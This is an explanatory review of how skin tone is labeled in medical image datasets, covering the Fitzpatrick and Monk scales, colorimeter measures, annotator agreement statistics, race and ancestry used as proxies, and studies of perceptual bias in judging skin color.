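# Annotating skin tone in medical images: social context and the choice between perceived and self-reported labels

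## What a skin tone label is and why medical datasets need one

A skin tone label on a medical image records how light or dark the pictured person's skin is. Developers of medical artificial intelligence (AI) systems add these labels to collections of photographs, mainly in dermatology, where a system may use a picture of a mole to estimate the chance that the mole is cancerous. The labels let developers check whether the system works as well on dark skin as on light skin.

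Suppose a clinic has a photograph of a mole on the forearm of a woman whose record lists her as Hispanic. She tells the clinic that she burns a little in the sun and tans easily, which makes her type IV on the Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) scale, which sorts skin into six types by how it burns and tans. On the Monk Skin Tone (MST) scale, a chart of ten shades from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), she picks shade 4. A dermatologist who sees only the photograph records Fitzpatrick III, and a paid worker in another country picks Monk 5. A colorimeter, a handheld device that measures skin color under its own fixed light, gives 30 degrees on a scale where lower numbers mean darker skin.

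The woman's two answers are self-reported labels. The dermatologist and the paid worker are annotators, people who label images of others, and their answers are perceived labels. The colorimeter's reading is a measured label. In this hypothetical case, all five labels could come from honest, careful work because they do not all describe the same thing.

### Counting, auditing and training

The simplest use of skin tone labels is to count who is in a dataset, but even that count depends on the scale. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, recruited 64 patients at a New York cancer center in roughly equal numbers from each Fitzpatrick type. Each type accounts for between 91 and 110 of 587 skin lesion images from these patients, so the set looks balanced on the Fitzpatrick scale. On the Monk scale, the same images cluster at the light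 end, with 254 in shades 2 and 3, 27 in shade 8, 11 in shade 9 and none in shade 10.

Labels also make it possible to run a fairness audit, which compares a system's accuracy or errors across groups, in this case skin tone groups. To audit OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026) selected 460 lesions from a public dataset, 92 from each of its five skin tone classes (*Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*). Equal group sizes keep the estimate for dark skin from being much less precise than the one for light skin.

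The choice of scale can change what an audit finds. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on their 587 images of presumed benign lesions and compared risk scores across skin tone groups. When they grouped the images by Fitzpatrick type, only type VI had scores that differed from the rest. When they grouped them by Monk shade, shades 8 and 9 both differed, and the scores diverged more steeply as the shades grew further apart. Those two shades had only 38 images between them, which is enough to justify a closer look at very dark skin but too few to measure the problem.

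Developers can use skin tone labels during training to show the model each group equally often, or to adjust the model until it performs better on its lowest-scoring group. *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) presents a model designed to be similarly accurate across the Fitzpatrick skin types. Its accuracy on its lowest-scoring group was 41.40% on Fitzpatrick17k, a set of photographs from online dermatology atlases.

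### The evidence of unequal accuracy

Much of the concern goes back to one dataset. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2021) gathered 440 photographs of lesions from Stanford clinics, all diagnosed by biopsy. They tried to pair each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI) with one on light skin (types I and II) with the same diagnosis, from a patient of the same gender and similar age. They then tested three algorithms. The scores below are areas under the curve (AUC), which give the chance that an algorithm rates a randomly chosen malignant lesion as more suspicious than a randomly chosen benign one. Guessing gives 0.5.

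| Algorithm | All diseases, types I–II | All diseases, types V–VI | Common diseases, types I–II | Common diseases, types V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The confidence intervals for light and dark skin overlap, so these gaps in AUC are less certain than they look. ModelDerm's gap disappeared when Daneshjou and colleagues excluded uncommon diseases, but the other two algorithms' gaps remained. The differences in cancer detection are stronger evidence of a disparity. DeepDerm detected 69% of malignant lesions on light skin and 23% on dark skin, while ModelDerm detected 41% and 12%.

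The same study shows how missing labels can hamper training. The team retrained DeepDerm with three methods that aim to make a model work well across groups. These methods require a group label for each training image, but the images had no skin type labels. The team used the source of each image as a stand-in, and the gap did not shrink significantly. According to the review *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, the 2022 journal version of the study reports that targeted fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected images, did reduce the gap.

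Later work also finds a gap on average but leaves its cause in doubt. Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, pooled six studies and found an AUC of 0.89 for skin types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, asked whether skin tone or unfamiliar disease reduces accuracy more. On the Stanford images, which by then numbered 656, the best and worst skin type groups differed by 0.10 to 0.18 in balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the diagnostic classes). One model did worst on the lightest group and another on the darkest. A model trained on skin cancer images scored 0.62 on familiar material but 0.21 on a collection made up mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions outside its training.

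This correction is useful but limited. The two comparisons use different tasks with different numbers of classes, so the sizes of the drops are not exactly comparable. Each test group also had only 55 to 77 images, and the gap between the best and worst groups will be above zero by chance alone. Finding out whether a given system fails on dark skin, and by how much, still requires testing that system on images labeled for both skin tone and disease.

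### Why archives rarely hold a label

Clinicians seldom record a patient's skin tone in routine care, and developers take most of their training images from clinical archives. Weir, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research*, cite a review in which only 7 of 70 deep learning algorithms came with any information about skin tone. By the time someone wants the label, the patient has left, so nobody can measure their skin with a colorimeter, and asking for a self-reported label would mean tracing them.

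So researchers fill the gap with whatever information they have. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (2024) draws on 2,500 Stanford cases, using the clinician's estimate of Fitzpatrick type from the health record, or the researchers' own estimate by eye if the record had none. Daneshjou and colleagues first searched for patients who described themselves as Black, then took the skin type from the clinical note and checked it against the photographs. Tjiu and Lu's protocol allowed skin type to be inferred from a study's country, with Taiwan standing for types III to IV. Their pooled comparison, which splits the scale between types III and IV, included only studies that reported results by skin tone group. A single "skin type" column can therefore mix judgments from several sources, and later users will not know unless the sources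 are documented.

### Five things that a label may describe

Much of the confusion over skin tone labels comes from treating five different properties as one.

Pigment is the most physical of them. Cells in the outer layer of the skin produce melanin, which gives skin its brown tint, and hemoglobin in the blood adds red and purple-blue. People of all skin colors have similar numbers of pigment-producing cells at a given body site. Their color varies with how much melanin these cells make and how the skin packages it. *Melanometry for objective evaluation of skin pigmentation in pulse oximetry studies* (Vasudevan, Vogt and colleagues, 2024), a review from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), puts the melanin content of Black skin at roughly three to six times that of white skin. Measuring melanin directly requires a biopsy. Pigment also differs between parts of the body and changes with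 sun exposure, so researchers distinguish constitutive color, the baseline at a sheltered site such as the inner upper arm, from facultative color, which includes any tan.

Reaction to sun is a response that unfolds over hours and days. It depends partly on pigment, but a photograph does not show it.

Perceived and self-reported skin tone are both judgments. Perceived skin tone varies with the lighting, the body part and the viewer. People reporting their own skin tone have seen their skin in every season and compare it with that of family and neighbors, context that an annotator looking at one close-up of a forearm lacks.

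Race is a social category, and each racial group contains a wide range of skin colors. *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* (Del Bino, Duval and Bernerd, 2018), a paper by L'Oréal researchers, summarizes colorimeter readings from several countries. On a six-class scale from very light to dark, people of African descent in France and the United States ranged from intermediate to dark, and people in India and Thailand ranged from light to dark. Race does not determine how skin reacts to the sun either. Of the ten patients whom Weir and colleagues classed as Fitzpatrick IV, four were white, two were Black, one was Asian, one was American Indian, and two gave another answer.

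The property a dataset should record depends on what causes the error. An image classifier works from pixel colors. A pulse oximeter, the fingertip device that estimates blood oxygen, shines light through the skin, so melanin can interfere with it directly. Late diagnosis may depend more on how clinics treat people they see as dark-skinned or as Black. In *Skin Tone and Medical Devices*, a presentation on the FDA's website, Monk argues for collecting both subjective and objective measures because each may pick up a different mechanism.

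### The Fitzpatrick types

Thomas Fitzpatrick, a dermatologist at Harvard, devised his skin types in 1975 for a psoriasis treatment that combines a light-sensitizing drug with ultraviolet light. Doctors had to choose a safe first dose and could not reliably judge it by appearance. According to EyeWiki's *The Fitzpatrick Scale*, patients with similar hair and eye color often tolerated different doses. Fitzpatrick instead used a questionnaire about how red the skin turned a day after the first strong sun of the summer, and how tanned it was after a week. The original scale had four types, all for white skin. Types V and VI, for brown and black skin, were added later.

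Weir and colleagues used a current version. Patients said how they would burn and tan after an hour outdoors without sunscreen, and a dermatologist turned the answer into a type:

| Type | Reaction to sun |
|---|---|
| I | Always burns, does not tan |
| II | Burns easily, tans poorly |
| III | Tans after an initial burn |
| IV | Burns minimally, tans easily |
| V | Rarely burns, tans darkly and easily |
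| VI | Never burns, always tans darkly |

The Fitzpatrick scale historically combines two measures, although it is worded as one continuous measure. Del Bino and colleagues point out that types I to IV are based on the skin's response to ultraviolet light, and types V and VI on skin color or ethnic origin.

People who wanted a quick way to sort faces or photographs later put a color swatch beside each Fitzpatrick type and matched by eye, without asking anyone about sunburn. According to Vasudevan and colleagues, no standard set of swatches exists. *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales* (Cu, Dundas and colleagues, 2025) used swatches from a chart found online. Monk objects that the usual swatches cover a narrow middle range, too dark for many light-skinned people and too light for many dark-skinned people. A "Fitzpatrick III" label in a dataset may therefore record an answer about sunburn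 or a match to one of several charts. Either way, the types correspond only loosely to measured skin color, though regulators and researchers have used them widely.

### The Monk scale

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist who studies discrimination by skin color, designed a scale for skin color alone. Monk chose its ten shades using fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software that generates faces for psychology experiments, and world maps of skin tone and ultraviolet exposure. Researchers then used the scale in interviews and national surveys, including a long-running US study of older adults that adopted it in 2021. Google later released the scale publicly and used it in its photo products.

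The user prints the card with accurate color, punches a hole in each swatch, and moves the card over the skin to find the swatch that best matches the skin visible through its hole. An annotator labeling photographs compares each image with the same shades on a screen.

The main evidence for the Monk scale's design concerns whether people feel represented by it. Monk and Google researchers surveyed 2,214 people in the United States, who judged the scale more inclusive than the Fitzpatrick chart and saw no meaningful difference between its ten shades and a 40-shade cosmetics palette. This supports keeping the scale short but does not establish that the shades are the right ones. Weir and colleagues complain that no public document explains exactly how Monk selected or spaced them.

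### CIELAB and the individual typology angle

Instruments usually describe color in CIELAB, a system the International Commission on Illumination introduced in 1976 to approximate human vision. It gives every color three numerical coordinates. L* is lightness, from 0 (black) to 100 (white). The coordinate a* runs from green to red, so it is higher for flushed skin, and b* runs from blue to yellow.

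The shades on the Monk scale are not evenly spaced in lightness. Converting the color codes on Monk's printed card to L* puts the three lightest shades within about two points of one another, and shades 5 and 6 about 23 points apart. The size of a one-shade disagreement therefore depends on where it falls on the scale.

To place skin on a single line from light to dark, researchers combine lightness and yellowness into the individual typology angle (ITA), in degrees:

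ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

Skin with an L* of 65 and a b* of 15 gives (65 − 50)/15 = 1, which is the tangent of 45°. Skin with an L* of 40 and the same b* gives −10/15, or about −0.67, and an angle of about −34°. Lower angles mean darker skin, and the angle is negative when L* is below 50.

The angle also depends on yellowness. If b* rises from 15 to 20 with no change in lightness, the lighter skin's angle drops from 45° to about 37° and the darker skin's rises from −34° to about −27°. The formula does not include redness, but blood can still shift the angle because it affects lightness and yellowness.

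Del Bino and colleagues divide the angle into six classes: very light (above 55°), light (41° to 55°), intermediate (28° to 41°), tan (10° to 28°), brown (−30° to 10°) and dark (below −30°). With these classes, the change in b* alone moves the first skin from light to intermediate and the second from dark to brown. The classes also have unequal widths, with intermediate spanning 13 degrees and brown spanning 40. The original version had only four classes, all above 10°, and was based on measurements of people of European ancestry. For that reason, Weir and colleagues used the angle itself instead of the classes.

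### How to measure agreement between annotators

Whoever uses perceived labels will want to know whether another annotator would have given the same ones. Suppose two annotators rate five patients on the Monk scale:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | Patient 4 | Patient 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator A | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Annotator B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Both put the patients in the same order, so any statistic based on ranking gives a perfect score. But they disagree on every label, because B always chooses one shade darker.

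Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the average disagreement to the average disagreement expected by chance. Here the annotators differ by 1 shade on average. Pairing each of A's five ratings with each of B's five gives the average difference expected by chance, which is 1.8 shades. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 1/1.8, or 0.44. This calculation uses linear weights, so a two-shade difference counts twice as much as a one-shade difference. With squared weights it counts four times as much, and the same ratings give a kappa of 0.80, so a kappa is hard to interpret unless its weighting scheme is reported.

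The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the people rated. In the example, the variance between patients is 2.5. The annotators' average ratings, 4 and 5, add a variance of 0.5, so the ICC is 2.5/(2.5 + 0.5), or 0.83. Another common version, the ICC for consistency, ignores a constant offset between annotators and would be 1. Because the ICC is a share, it depends on who is in the sample. If the patients were more alike, with a variance of 0.5, the same one-shade offset would lower the ICC to 0.50.

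If B rates everyone three shades darker than A instead of one, B still ranks the patients in the same order, but linearly weighted kappa falls to 0.03 and the ICC to 0.36. An auditor who counts shade 6 and above as dark skin would find one dark-skinned patient in A's labels and four in B's.

Real annotators can rank skin tones in nearly the same order but still disagree on the labels. Cu and colleagues had three annotators label facial images of 90 hospital patients in San Francisco. On the Fitzpatrick chart, Kendall's W, a measure of shared ranking, was 0.90 out of 1, but weighted kappa, which measures agreement on the labels themselves, was 0.63, 0.39 and 0.29 for the three pairs of annotators. The ICC for the average of all three annotators' ratings was 0.66, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.87. This implies an ICC of about 0.39 for one annotator working alone, below the 0.50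 threshold under which Vasudevan and colleagues class agreement as poor.

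## How social categories enter the label

Some disagreement between annotators is random, and some follows social categories such as race and ethnicity. These categories can shape a label before anyone looks at a photograph, when the makers of a dataset use race, ethnicity or family origin as a proxy for skin tone. When annotators do look at a photograph, a face, a name or another racial cue may lead them to pick a lighter or darker shade for the same skin.

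### Family origin as shorthand for skin color

PAD-UFES-20 is a public dataset from a skin lesion program at the Federal University of Espírito Santo in Brazil. Each of its 2,298 entries contains a photograph, one of six diagnoses, and other facts about the patient and the lesion. Two columns give the countries from which the patient's father and mother descend, and another gives the Fitzpatrick type.

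For *The Social Construction of Categorical Data*, Willem (2025) interviewed three of the dataset's creators and learned that they meant the descent columns as a shorthand for skin color. André Pacheco, who leads the project, explained that a patient of German descent is probably very white (Fitzpatrick type I or II) and works on a farm in the sun, which raises the risk of skin cancer. Many patients trace their families to Pomerania, a region between Germany and Poland. The team entered Pomerania as a country because these patients call themselves Pomeranian.

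The Fitzpatrick column was a backup for patients who could not say where their families came from. Pacheco considered the scale subjective, since one doctor may call a patient type II and another type III. But he also said that Brazilians of Italian descent can be very white or, because of mixing between groups, type III or IV. By his account, doctors may differ by one step on the scale, while people with the same ancestral country may differ by two or three, so the Fitzpatrick type was probably the better label.

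The descent columns also had other uses, such as statistics on where patients came from. Similarly, the team recorded piped water and sewage connections partly as a sign of family income. They left some of these columns out of their own analyses but published them in case others found a use for them. The published description of the descent columns does not mention skin color, so later users would not learn from it that the team had skin color in mind.

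Willem's team also tested whether the columns help a model diagnose lesions. They removed duplicates and incomplete entries, which left 1,474 entries, and trained an image classifier that combines the photograph with the patient's data. One version received the true data and another received random values in every column. Fourteen more versions each received random values in a single column, such as the father's descent or the Fitzpatrick type. If a column holds useful information, replacing it with random values should lower the score. The team trained every version five times.

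The effect of scrambling varied by diagnosis. Scrambling all the columns lowered the AUC for squamous cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, from 0.89 to 0.80. The AUC changed by only 0.01 for ordinary moles and did not change for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. Scrambling the patient's cancer history alone lowered the AUC for melanoma by 0.04. Scrambling the father's descent raised the AUC for seborrheic keratosis by 0.01, but this difference is too small to interpret because each test used only about 220 images across six diagnoses.

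The design also makes it hard to judge the descent columns. Scrambling one column at a time can hide the value of information that several columns share, because a model that loses the father's descent still has the mother's descent and the Fitzpatrick type. The test images came from the same dataset as the training images, so a column that is useful only among farmers of European descent in Espírito Santo would still look useful. Willem calls the experiment exploratory and says it needs replication. The interviews are better evidence of whether a column describes anyone's skin, because the experiment measures only whether the column helps with diagnosis.

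### Why a label may not travel

A crude stand-in for skin color does limited harm where nearly everyone has light skin. Pacheco told Willem that 98% of the people on whom his team now uses its model have skin types below IV. The trouble starts when developers elsewhere download the data, because the meaning of a social category depends on where people use it. Willem illustrates this with the categories in three national censuses:

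| | United States | Brazil | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | White; Black or African American; American Indian or Alaska Native; Asian; Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander; Some Other Race | White; brown; black; yellow (of Asian descent); Indigenous | No racial categories since the Second World War; "migration background" instead |
| Main basis | Descent | Appearance | Migration of the person or family |
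| Who chooses the race | Census employees until 1970, then the person | The person, since 1950 | Nobody |

The American list follows a federal standard from 1997, which also let people choose more than one race. A man with light brown skin, one Black parent and one white parent could therefore mark Black, white or both in the United States. In Brazil he might choose brown, while the German census would record only whether his family had migrated. The Brazilian answer comes closest to describing his skin, but none of the three gives a shade. A developer who merged medical records from all three countries would have to guess the shade. Annotators from these countries may also apply different categories to the same photograph.

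The descent columns in PAD-UFES-20 are closer to the German approach than to the Brazilian one. An entry of "Germany" suggests pale skin in that dataset because the team recruited heavily among families of European immigrants, but patients in a Berlin clinic whose parents both come from Germany could have any skin color.

### Shades assigned from ethnicity

Some researchers go further and convert ethnicity into a numbered shade. Bondarenko, Menon and Elgendi (2025), in *Demographic bias in public remote photoplethysmography datasets*, reviewed 100 studies of software that estimates heart rate from ordinary video of a face, using the faint color changes that come with each pulse. They wanted to know which skin tones the public datasets behind these studies covered. Where a dataset had only an ethnic description, they assigned Monk shades by a rule of thumb:

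| Description of participants | Monk shades |
|---|---|
| White | 1–3 |
| Asian | 3–6 |
| Black and Latino | 4–10 |
| "Varying skin tones" | 1–10 |

A dataset with several descriptions was assigned the shades for all of them. Bondarenko and colleagues call the mapping imprecise and only illustrative, and recommend that future datasets report skin tone directly. The colorimeter readings from India and Thailand that Del Bino and colleagues summarized vary too widely to fit easily into four middle shades.

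As a check, two of the three researchers rated people in the PURE dataset by eye on the Monk scale. Their ratings never differed by more than one shade. This is weak support for the rule, because PURE contains only ten people, most of them white, and one rater gave everyone the same shade. Raters could easily agree on so few similar faces even if the rule failed for other people.

The review's main finding is about ethnicity and does not depend on the shades. In the median dataset, white people made up nearly 45% of participants, and Black and Latino people less than 25%, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This is a good reason to recruit more widely, but the number of people with very dark skin in these datasets remains unknown.

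Inferring skin tone from ethnicity can also hide a failure that an audit should catch. Suppose a system misses 5% of melanomas on medium brown skin and 20% on very dark skin. Of 100 Black patients with melanoma, 60 have medium brown skin and 40 have very dark skin. The system will miss 3 cancers in the first group and 8 in the second, or 11% overall. An auditor who gives all 100 patients the same skin tone label will find only the overall rate and miss the higher rate on very dark skin.

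### Race, color and colorism

Monk (2021) notes that Americans use "race" and "color" interchangeably, so that "color" often just means membership in a racial group. Colorism is discrimination based on how light or dark a person's skin is. It can occur among people of the same race, so the concept depends on keeping race and color separate. Abrajano, Elmendorf and Quinn, in *Measuring Perceived Skin Color*, cite studies in which darker-skinned Black, Mexican and Cuban Americans faced more discrimination at work than lighter-skinned members of the same groups. Darker-skinned Black Americans also had worse medical outcomes than lighter-skinned ones. A dataset that records only race cannot show these differences.

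The distinction between race and color depends partly on place. Dixon and Telles (2017) argue that the idea of colorism as separate from racism developed in research on the United States and does not apply straightforwardly elsewhere. English speakers may find it easier to tell race from color, while the line is less clear in non-English-speaking Western countries. In Brazil, the census defines race mainly by appearance, so a question about race is also partly about color.

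Colorism is also a reason to examine the annotators. In a society that links lighter skin with whiteness and higher status, people may see someone's skin as lighter or darker depending on the group or class they think the person belongs to.

### Faces that look darker than they are

In the best-known experiments on this question, the psychologists Levin and Banaji (2006) digitally blended 16 faces of each race into a typical Black face and a typical white face. Both were in grayscale and had the same average brightness. Two philosophers have since examined the four experiments in detail: Bitter (2014), in *Is Low-Level Visual Experience Cognitively Penetrable?*, and Finley (2022), in *A defense of cognitive penetration and the face-race lightness illusion*.

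In the first experiment, participants adjusted the brightness of one face until it seemed to match another. They set it too light when matching a white face and too dark when matching a Black one. The second experiment added a racially ambiguous face, a mixture of the other two. Some participants learned it as "White" and others as "Black", then adjusted a plain gray patch to match it. Those who had learned it as "White" chose a lighter gray, and the distortion was larger than in the first experiment.

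The third experiment replaced the blended faces with line drawings filled in an even gray, so that no face had lighter or darker regions to attract attention. The effect was smaller but in the same direction. In the fourth, participants had to judge quickly whether two faces were of the same race while ignoring brightness. Faces that look equally light should be the hardest to tell apart. Participants were slowest when the Black face was slightly lighter than the white one, which suggests that the two looked equally light then.

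The results are open to several objections. Participants knew beforehand that the study concerned how people perceive the shading of faces of different races, so some may have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. In the first experiment, participants misjudged brightness even when both faces were copies of the same picture. A real distortion of vision should affect both copies equally and cancel out, so Bitter thinks at least part of the effect may come from how people respond. In the second experiment, participants first saw the ambiguous face beside a typical face of the other race, so the groups differed in more than the label.

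The images may explain part of the effect. Other researchers blurred the two original faces so heavily that most viewers saw no difference in race. In four runs of this test, between 61% and 72% of the viewers who saw no racial difference still judged the blurred Black face to be darker. The placement of light and shadow could produce that result even if racial categories had no influence. Light and shadow do not explain the effect in the line drawings, but that effect was much smaller.

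Philosophers use these experiments to debate whether a belief can change what a person sees or only what the person concludes from seeing it. Finley argues that a belief can change what a person sees, but Bitter doubts this. The distinction hardly matters for a dataset, since either process would lead the annotator to record the wrong skin tone.

The effect also occurs outside the United States. Lyngs, Cohen and colleagues, in *Hearing in color*, replicated it in Natal, a city in northeastern Brazil, even though many people regard racial categories there as more fluid. They then paired faces with recorded speech. Participants perceived faces as darker with a low-status accent than with a high-status one, so hearing a cue to class can also shift perceived skin tone.

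### The same face under two names

Changing only the name shown with a photograph avoids the problem of mismatched images. In *Colored Perceptions*, Garcia and Abascal (2016) showed 560 adults in the United States photographs of five men and five women and asked them to rate each person's skin on a chart of 11 shades from light to dark. In an earlier test, people had been about as likely to guess that each face was white as Hispanic. The researchers assigned the names at random, so the same woman was called Margaret for some participants and Margarita for others. The chart was on the screen just below the face, and participants could take their time.

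| | Non-Hispanic name | Hispanic name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faces | 3.45 | 3.71 | 0.26 |
| Women's faces | 3.09 | 3.24 | 0.16 |
| Men's faces | 3.80 | 4.17 | 0.37 |

Garcia and Abascal describe the overall difference as about a quarter of people choosing one shade darker. Nobody rated the same face under both names, so the study measured the average shift but not how many people shifted. The researchers also could not separate ethnicity from class, because when they tested possible names, people associated every distinctively Hispanic name with a lower class background than the non-Hispanic ones.

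A shift of a quarter of a shade is small compared with the ordinary disagreement in the same experiment, where about two thirds of the ratings of a typical face fell between 2.2 and 4.9. Averaging ratings from more annotators reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it does not remove a shift that most annotators share.

### Surrounding and preceding faces

An annotator's judgment of one person also depends on who else is in view. Brooks, Sturman and Gwinn (2020), in *Shining a Light on Race*, placed a computer-generated head among other heads, either all Black or all white, under the same simulated lighting. The central heads ran from fully Black to fully white in five steps. Thirty-two students in Sydney, most of them probably white, rated the lightness of the central head's skin from 0 to 100.

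On average, the skin scored 49.0 among white faces and 52.1 among Black faces. The difference was greatest for heads that were half Black and half white, which scored 49.8 among white faces and 58.0 among Black faces. The researchers found no significant difference for three of the five steps, including the fully white heads.

This contrast effect does not require thinking about race, since a gray rectangle also looks darker on a white background than on a black one. When Brooks and colleagues asked the same students how typically white or Black each head looked, the half-and-half heads looked whiter among white faces, although their skin looked darker. If the surrounding faces had changed the students' view of skin tone by changing their view of race, both ratings should have changed in the same direction.

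The faces that an annotator has just rated have a similar influence. Abrajano and colleagues recruited 443 Black and 457 white workers on an online job platform and had each rate 24 photographs of faces on the Massey-Martin scale, a palette of ten hands numbered from light to dark that is common in social surveys. In fourteen of the 24 positions, some workers saw only white faces and others saw only Black faces. The other ten positions held a random mix, and the researchers compared the ratings of those faces. Workers who had been shown the white faces rated the mixed faces 0.48 points darker on average than workers who had been shown the Black faces. The difference was 0.63 points for the sixth photograph, which followed five white or five Black faces in a row.

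The worker's race mattered about as much. White workers rated Black faces about half a point darker than Black workers did, and white faces 0.2 points darker. Half of the workers memorized the palette, as survey interviewers do, while the others had it on the screen next to each face. Having the palette in view reduced neither effect. Shifts of this size can move many images across an audit's cutoff between light and dark skin.

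### Interviewers who met the same people

In surveys, an interviewer usually rates the respondent's skin in person. The General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, happened to do this for the same people in 2012 and 2014. Hannon and DeFina (2016), in *Reliability Concerns in Measuring Respondent Skin Tone by Interviewer Observation*, used the two sets of ratings to see how well interviewers agree. Abrajano and colleagues give their results as intraclass correlations:

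| | Black respondents | Latino respondents |
|---|---|---|
| All who were rated twice | 0.451 | 0.079 |
| Those known to have had two different interviewers | 0.279 | 0.003 |

When two different interviewers rated the same Latino respondent, the first rating was almost no help in predicting the second. Similar skin tones within a group also lower the intraclass correlation (ICC), and some respondents may have been more tanned in one year than in the other. But Hannon and DeFina also found, without relying on the ICC, that fewer than a quarter of the Black respondents whom interviewers placed in the three darkest categories in 2012 were in those categories again in 2014.

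*Implementing the PERLA Skin Tone Scale in the GSS* (Wells, 2026) reports that interviewers for the General Social Survey had put between a third and a half of all respondents in the lightest category. The palette was part of the problem, so in 2024 the survey switched to a chart from a research project on race in Latin America, which separates light tones more finely. Survey staff found two versions of that chart on university websites, with different light shades. They adopted the official 11 shades and added the palest one from the other version, making 12. The survey also began asking some respondents to rate themselves.

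Disagreement could reflect random error rather than bias, because interviewers who matched skin to a palette from memory would make many mistakes. To detect bias, researchers need a reference that does not depend on human perception. *Gender, Socioeconomic Status, and Perceptions of Skin Color*, a conference paper from August 2026, uses colorimeter readings from a 2019 survey of about 7,000 Mexicans. Among people with the same reading, interviewers tended to rate richer people as lighter than poorer people, and women as lighter than men. They also rated Indigenous men as darker than the readings implied, and the effect was weaker for Indigenous women.

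These results come from real interviews on a large scale and fit what the experiments with names and accents found. The results may overstate the bias somewhat, because a colorimeter reading is an imperfect record of a person's overall skin tone. If richer Mexicans have lighter skin on average, interviewers could notice a true difference that a single reading misses, and the analysis would count it as bias.

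### From faces to close-ups of lesions

None of these experiments used pictures of lesions. A close-up of a mole on a forearm shows no facial features, so an annotator has far less reason to assign the patient to a racial group. The studies of faces and names are therefore weak evidence of bias when annotators see only tightly cropped images and no other information.

Many medical labels, such as a Fitzpatrick type in a clinical note, come from a clinician who met the patient, saw their face and probably knew their name. Any influence those cues had on the label remains, even if the only photograph in the dataset shows two inches of skin. Checking the label against the photograph later may not remove that influence. Daneshjou and colleagues made such a check, but anyone who does so knowing that the search began with Black patients has a racial cue in mind.

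Contrast effects do not depend on racial cues, so they should carry over to close-ups more readily. A white ruler or a strip of gauze beside a lesion could make the skin around it look darker, as a white background does to a gray patch. The effect of preceding images is harder to predict, because the faces that Abrajano and colleagues used differed in both race and skin tone. A run of pale forearms would have the same influence as a run of white faces if the contrast in tone caused the shift, but close-ups would be largely unaffected if race caused it.

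Cropping also removes information that annotators need. The same skin sends more light to the camera under a bright lamp than in a dim room. Brooks and colleagues explain that people allow for this by using other objects in the scene to judge the lighting. A tight crop leaves few such objects, which makes the image more ambiguous, and in their experiment the surrounding faces had the most influence on the most ambiguous heads. A name or race shown in the margin of the screen might therefore influence the label of a close-up more than that of a full face, or it might have no effect without a face. Researchers could test this by repeating Garcia and Abascal's experiment with lesion photographs and randomly assigned names.

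## Collecting labels from patients

A clinic can avoid relying on a stranger's judgment by asking patients to label their own skin tone. Their answers still depend on how staff ask, and if clinics use different forms, two similar groups of patients can look different in the data.

### The wording of the question

Some forms ask about skin color and sunburn in the same question. In *Are the Fitzpatrick Skin Phototypes Valid for Cancer Risk Assessment* (Sommers, Fargo and colleagues, 2019), interviewers read six descriptions to women in Philadelphia and San Juan, Puerto Rico, including "fair, sometimes burns" for type III and "dark brown or black, never burns" for type VI. No description on this list fits a woman with dark brown skin who sometimes burns. She would be type VI by color but might be type III by sunburn. Of about 180 Black participants, 22 chose type III, and the data don't record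 whether they based that choice on color or sunburn.

The phrasing also matters when a form asks only how the patient's skin reacts to the sun. According to Dermcast's *When Words Are Not Equal*, the same person can receive different Fitzpatrick types depending on how the question is phrased and whether the patient or the doctor decides. If a dataset pools clinics that used different forms, some of the differences in recorded skin type between clinics will come from the forms.

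Everyday words for color are no more reliable. Martin, Zaman and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter*, asked 188 people in Tucson, Arizona, whether the untanned skin of their inner upper arm was fair, medium or dark. They then used a colorimeter to measure the melanin index of the same spot, where a higher number means more pigment. White participants averaged 36 and Black participants 72. One person with an index of about 90 chose "fair", and another with an index of about 37 chose "dark". These answers may have been mistakes, but nobody could detect them in a dataset that recorded only the word.

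### A sun-reaction questionnaire or a color chart

People answer a sun-reaction questionnaire from memory or imagination. Someone who always wears sunscreen or stays indoors has to guess how an hour of strong sun would affect them. The same answer can also group very different people together. Martin and colleagues asked participants how tanned they became after repeated sun exposure. The ten people who reported no tan had the highest average melanin index on the forearm, slightly above that of people who tanned deeply. Martin and colleagues suspect that this group combined very fair people who cannot tan with naturally dark-skinned people who do not try to tan. In a group this small, one or two people with dark skin could have raised the average, but other studies have found the same mixture.

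With a color chart, patients match their skin as it looks now, so they have nothing to remember, but the right shade may be missing. When Martin and colleagues were designing their chart, volunteers from Nigeria and elsewhere in Africa told them that the darkest shade was too dark. The finished chart had nine shades, and people's choices correlated well with their melanin index (0.81 for the inner arm and 0.77 for the forearm, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But only three people chose one of the three darkest shades for their inner arm, so the result applies mainly to light and medium skin.

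People also give different answers at different times. When 146 participants used the chart again about a month later, the intraclass correlation (ICC) between their first and second answers ranged from 0.57 to 0.83, depending on the body site and on whether they answered online or in person. A clinic can estimate this variation in its own data by asking a small group of patients twice.

### Body site, mirror and light

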